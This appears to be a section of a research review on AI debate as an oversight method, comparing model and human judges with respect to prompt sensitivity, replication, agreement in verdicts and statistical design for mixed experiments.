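Judging each debate several times removes only the random part of a model's errors. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo at a high temperature, accuracy rose by about 4 points, and adding more votes did not raise it further. Based on the published figures, single verdicts were right about 79% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority of three would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 points. Many of the model's errors therefore recurred from run to run.

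### How the prompt changes the result

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides the clearest evidence that prompts matter. It uses a variant of debate in which one model, the proposer, answers a programming or logic problem, and a second model, the critic, says whether it agrees. The judge sees the problem and the exchange and decides whether the answer is correct. In consultancy, the judge sees only the proposer's answer and arguments.

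The researchers measured macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores for identifying correct answers and for identifying wrong ones. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's labels of that kind that are right) and recall (the share of answers of that kind that the judge finds). If 74% of answers are correct, a judge that approves every answer has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 43 out of 100.

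Debate improved this score by 14 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the differences were 1.4 and −0.2 points. The improvements occurred where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule.

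For one pairing, they kept all the arguments from 976 programming problems and repeated only the judging. They tried a larger judge from the same family, Qwen3.5, and a simpler prompt. The simpler prompt left out instructions such as treating the proposer's defence as biased and working through an example before deciding.

| Judge and prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Advantage of debate | 95% interval |
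|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original prompt | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 | 10.5 to 17.8 |
| Smaller judge, simpler prompt | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 | 4.5 to 10.3 |
| Larger judge, original prompt | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 to 5.8 |
| Larger judge, simpler prompt | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 | −0.5 to 4.4 |

Each interval is fairly narrow, but the first excludes the other three estimates. The intervals describe how the result would vary with other problems of the same kind, but not with another prompt or judge. The score in debate hardly changed. The advantage shrank because the judge did better in consultancy, and it was no longer statistically significant when both changes were made.

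Simplifying the prompt in the same way lowered the debate score from 78.7 to 73.2 with gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI. This may be partly because the software could read only 87% of the debate verdicts, down from more than 99%. The researchers also tried a small Qwen model as a replacement judge for another pairing, but they did not report its scores because it got stuck repeating itself so often.

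Instructions may affect people just as much, but testing four versions would require new judges or new questions for each version. With models, researchers can rerun the judging on stored transcripts, so a study that reports results for only one prompt omits an easy and informative check.

A large question set also needs a reliable answer key, because adding questions with the same faults makes an estimate more precise but no less misleading. The same team used AI models to review the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench and flagged problems in 57% of them. In the team's earlier debates on the uncorrected tasks, judges approved 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers blame ambiguous tasks and faulty tests rather than debate itself.

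### Rerunning an old model study

A study with model judges is easy to repeat only while the models remain available. Once a company withdraws a model from its servers, nobody outside the company can use it to judge new debates. A replacement from the same company may respond differently, as the two sizes of Qwen3.5 did. Researchers repeating a study with human judges can usually recruit similar people, even a few years later.

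Models with downloadable weights are safer in this respect because researchers can keep a copy. A useful compromise is to include at least one such model among the judges and to publish every transcript and verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides stored outputs, prompts, model identifiers and dates. With such records, others can recalculate the results even if the original judge is no longer available, though they cannot test that judge on new questions.

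### How well human results have repeated

Khan and colleagues ran eight successive experiments with human judges between November 2023 and January 2024, including the main test. Each used different questions, and the researchers changed the prompts, the word limits, the debating model or the way they selected arguments. Seven of the experiments included debates that judges read as finished transcripts, and accuracy in these debates stayed between 86% and 92%.

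That range is about as narrow as chance alone would produce. If judgments were divided evenly between the protocols in each experiment, the accuracies have standard errors of roughly 2 to 4 points, so seven results would typically spread over about 7 points even if the true accuracy never changed. There is no sign that the changes in questions and prompts had a large effect.

One of the eight experiments had no consultancies. In the other seven, debate always did better than consultancy. If the two protocols were equally good, debate would do better in all seven less than 1% of the time.

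But all the judges came from the same pool, so these experiments provide little evidence of how well other people would judge. The range also applies only to GPT-4 debaters, since accuracy was lower with weaker ones.

The study by Rahman and colleagues comes closest, among those described here, to an independent replication with new judges. It also used a different debating model and a different subject, and debate again led consultancy by 10 points. This suggests that the advantage does not depend on one pool of annotators or on hidden stories.

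This study is not a strict replication, because many things changed at once and consultancy always came first. Julian Michael, the lead author of the 2023 study, was also an author of this one, so the team was not entirely separate. The study by Carro and colleagues had no authors in common with the earlier human studies. Its 9-point difference in final accuracy is in the same direction but too imprecise to confirm the result. A stricter test would give new judges new stories under one of the original protocols.

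The table compares debate's advantage over consultancy for people and for models.

| Study | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 10 points | 22 points with GPT-4 Turbo |
| Rahman and colleagues | 10 points | Positive for every type of judge, up to 19 points with Qwen2.5-7B |
| Carro and colleagues | 9 points | 2 points with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Kenton and colleagues | – | Positive on all tasks |
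| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | – | −0.2 to 15.7 points of macro-F1 |

The human results are at least as consistent as the model results, except for the 2023 sessions with GPT-4 as debater, in which debate was 2 points worse. This does not prove that results with human judges are easier to replicate, because the model studies cover more tasks and the last one uses a consultant that chooses its own answer, a harder baseline to beat. There are also far fewer human studies, so their agreement may be partly luck.

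Some findings about debaters have not replicated across model studies either. Khan and colleagues found that choosing the most persuasive of several drafts made debaters stronger and judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues tried the same method with four drafts and saw no substantial benefit. They also found that debate did not reliably beat asking the judge model directly, except on reading tasks where the judge could not see the text.

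### Whether models and people give the same verdicts

A model can match people's average accuracy and still be a poor substitute for them. Rahman and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the same claims as people, under the same protocols. In debate, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, almost exactly as often as people, but it agreed with them on only 67.9% of the verdicts. Judges with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree about 58% of the time, so GPT-4o matched individual human verdicts only a little more often than we would expect from accuracy alone.

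The researchers also gave GPT-4o personas based on the participants' demographics and beliefs about COVID-19. In consultancy, this raised its agreement with the participants from 52.2% to 64.7%, but it made little difference in debate. When the debaters also knew the persona, GPT-4o's accuracy in debate rose to 78.5%, well above the participants' own, so a persona can make a model more accurate without making it a better substitute for human judges.

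People and models may also find different arguments persuasive. Khan and colleagues chose two weaker debaters that model judges had rated far apart, but the two produced very similar results with human judges. Letting judges question the debaters made model judges less accurate but made no difference to the accuracy of human judges.

### Using model and human judges together

The most practical approach is to use models to develop the experiment and people to test any claim about people. Before recruiting human judges, researchers can run hundreds of debates with model judges to find questions with faulty answers, debaters that give up when defending a false answer, and prompts that produce unusable transcripts. They should use several models from different companies, because a design tuned to one judge may depend on that judge's quirks. When Khan and colleagues used one model to select arguments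 and a different model to judge them, the judge's accuracy fell.

Model judges can't settle every design choice, because their preference for long arguments or against live questions might not carry over to people. Researchers should use a small human pilot to check the choices on which models and people seem most likely to differ. They should then finalize the design and use new questions for the main test.

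In the main test, people and models should judge the same finished transcripts. Otherwise, a difference between them could come from the quality of the debating. Consultancy normally requires a judge who asks questions, but Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo question the consultant, and a person then judged the finished transcript. Models can judge every transcript in both orders, while half of the people see one order and half see the other.

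Researchers should choose the number of human judges based on the effect they want to detect in people, regardless of how many model verdicts they have. They should report results separately for people and for each model, because thousands of model verdicts would outweigh a few hundred human ones in a pooled result.

Model verdicts can still make the human estimate slightly more precise. Suppose people judge a random sample of the transcripts and a model judges all of them. If the model does better on the sample than on the full set, the sample was probably a little easier than average, and researchers can lower the human estimate to allow for this:

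adjusted human accuracy = human accuracy + *b* × (model accuracy on all transcripts − model accuracy on the sample).

Here *b* is the slope from a regression of human correctness on model correctness. If the full set is much larger than the sample, the adjustment reduces the variance of the human estimate by a fraction *ρ*², where *ρ* is the correlation between human and model correctness.

The figures from Rahman and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.24 in debate, so using a judge like GPT-4o would reduce the number of human judgments needed by only about 6%. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce it by about half. Researchers should therefore measure the correlation in the pilot before deciding how many people to recruit.
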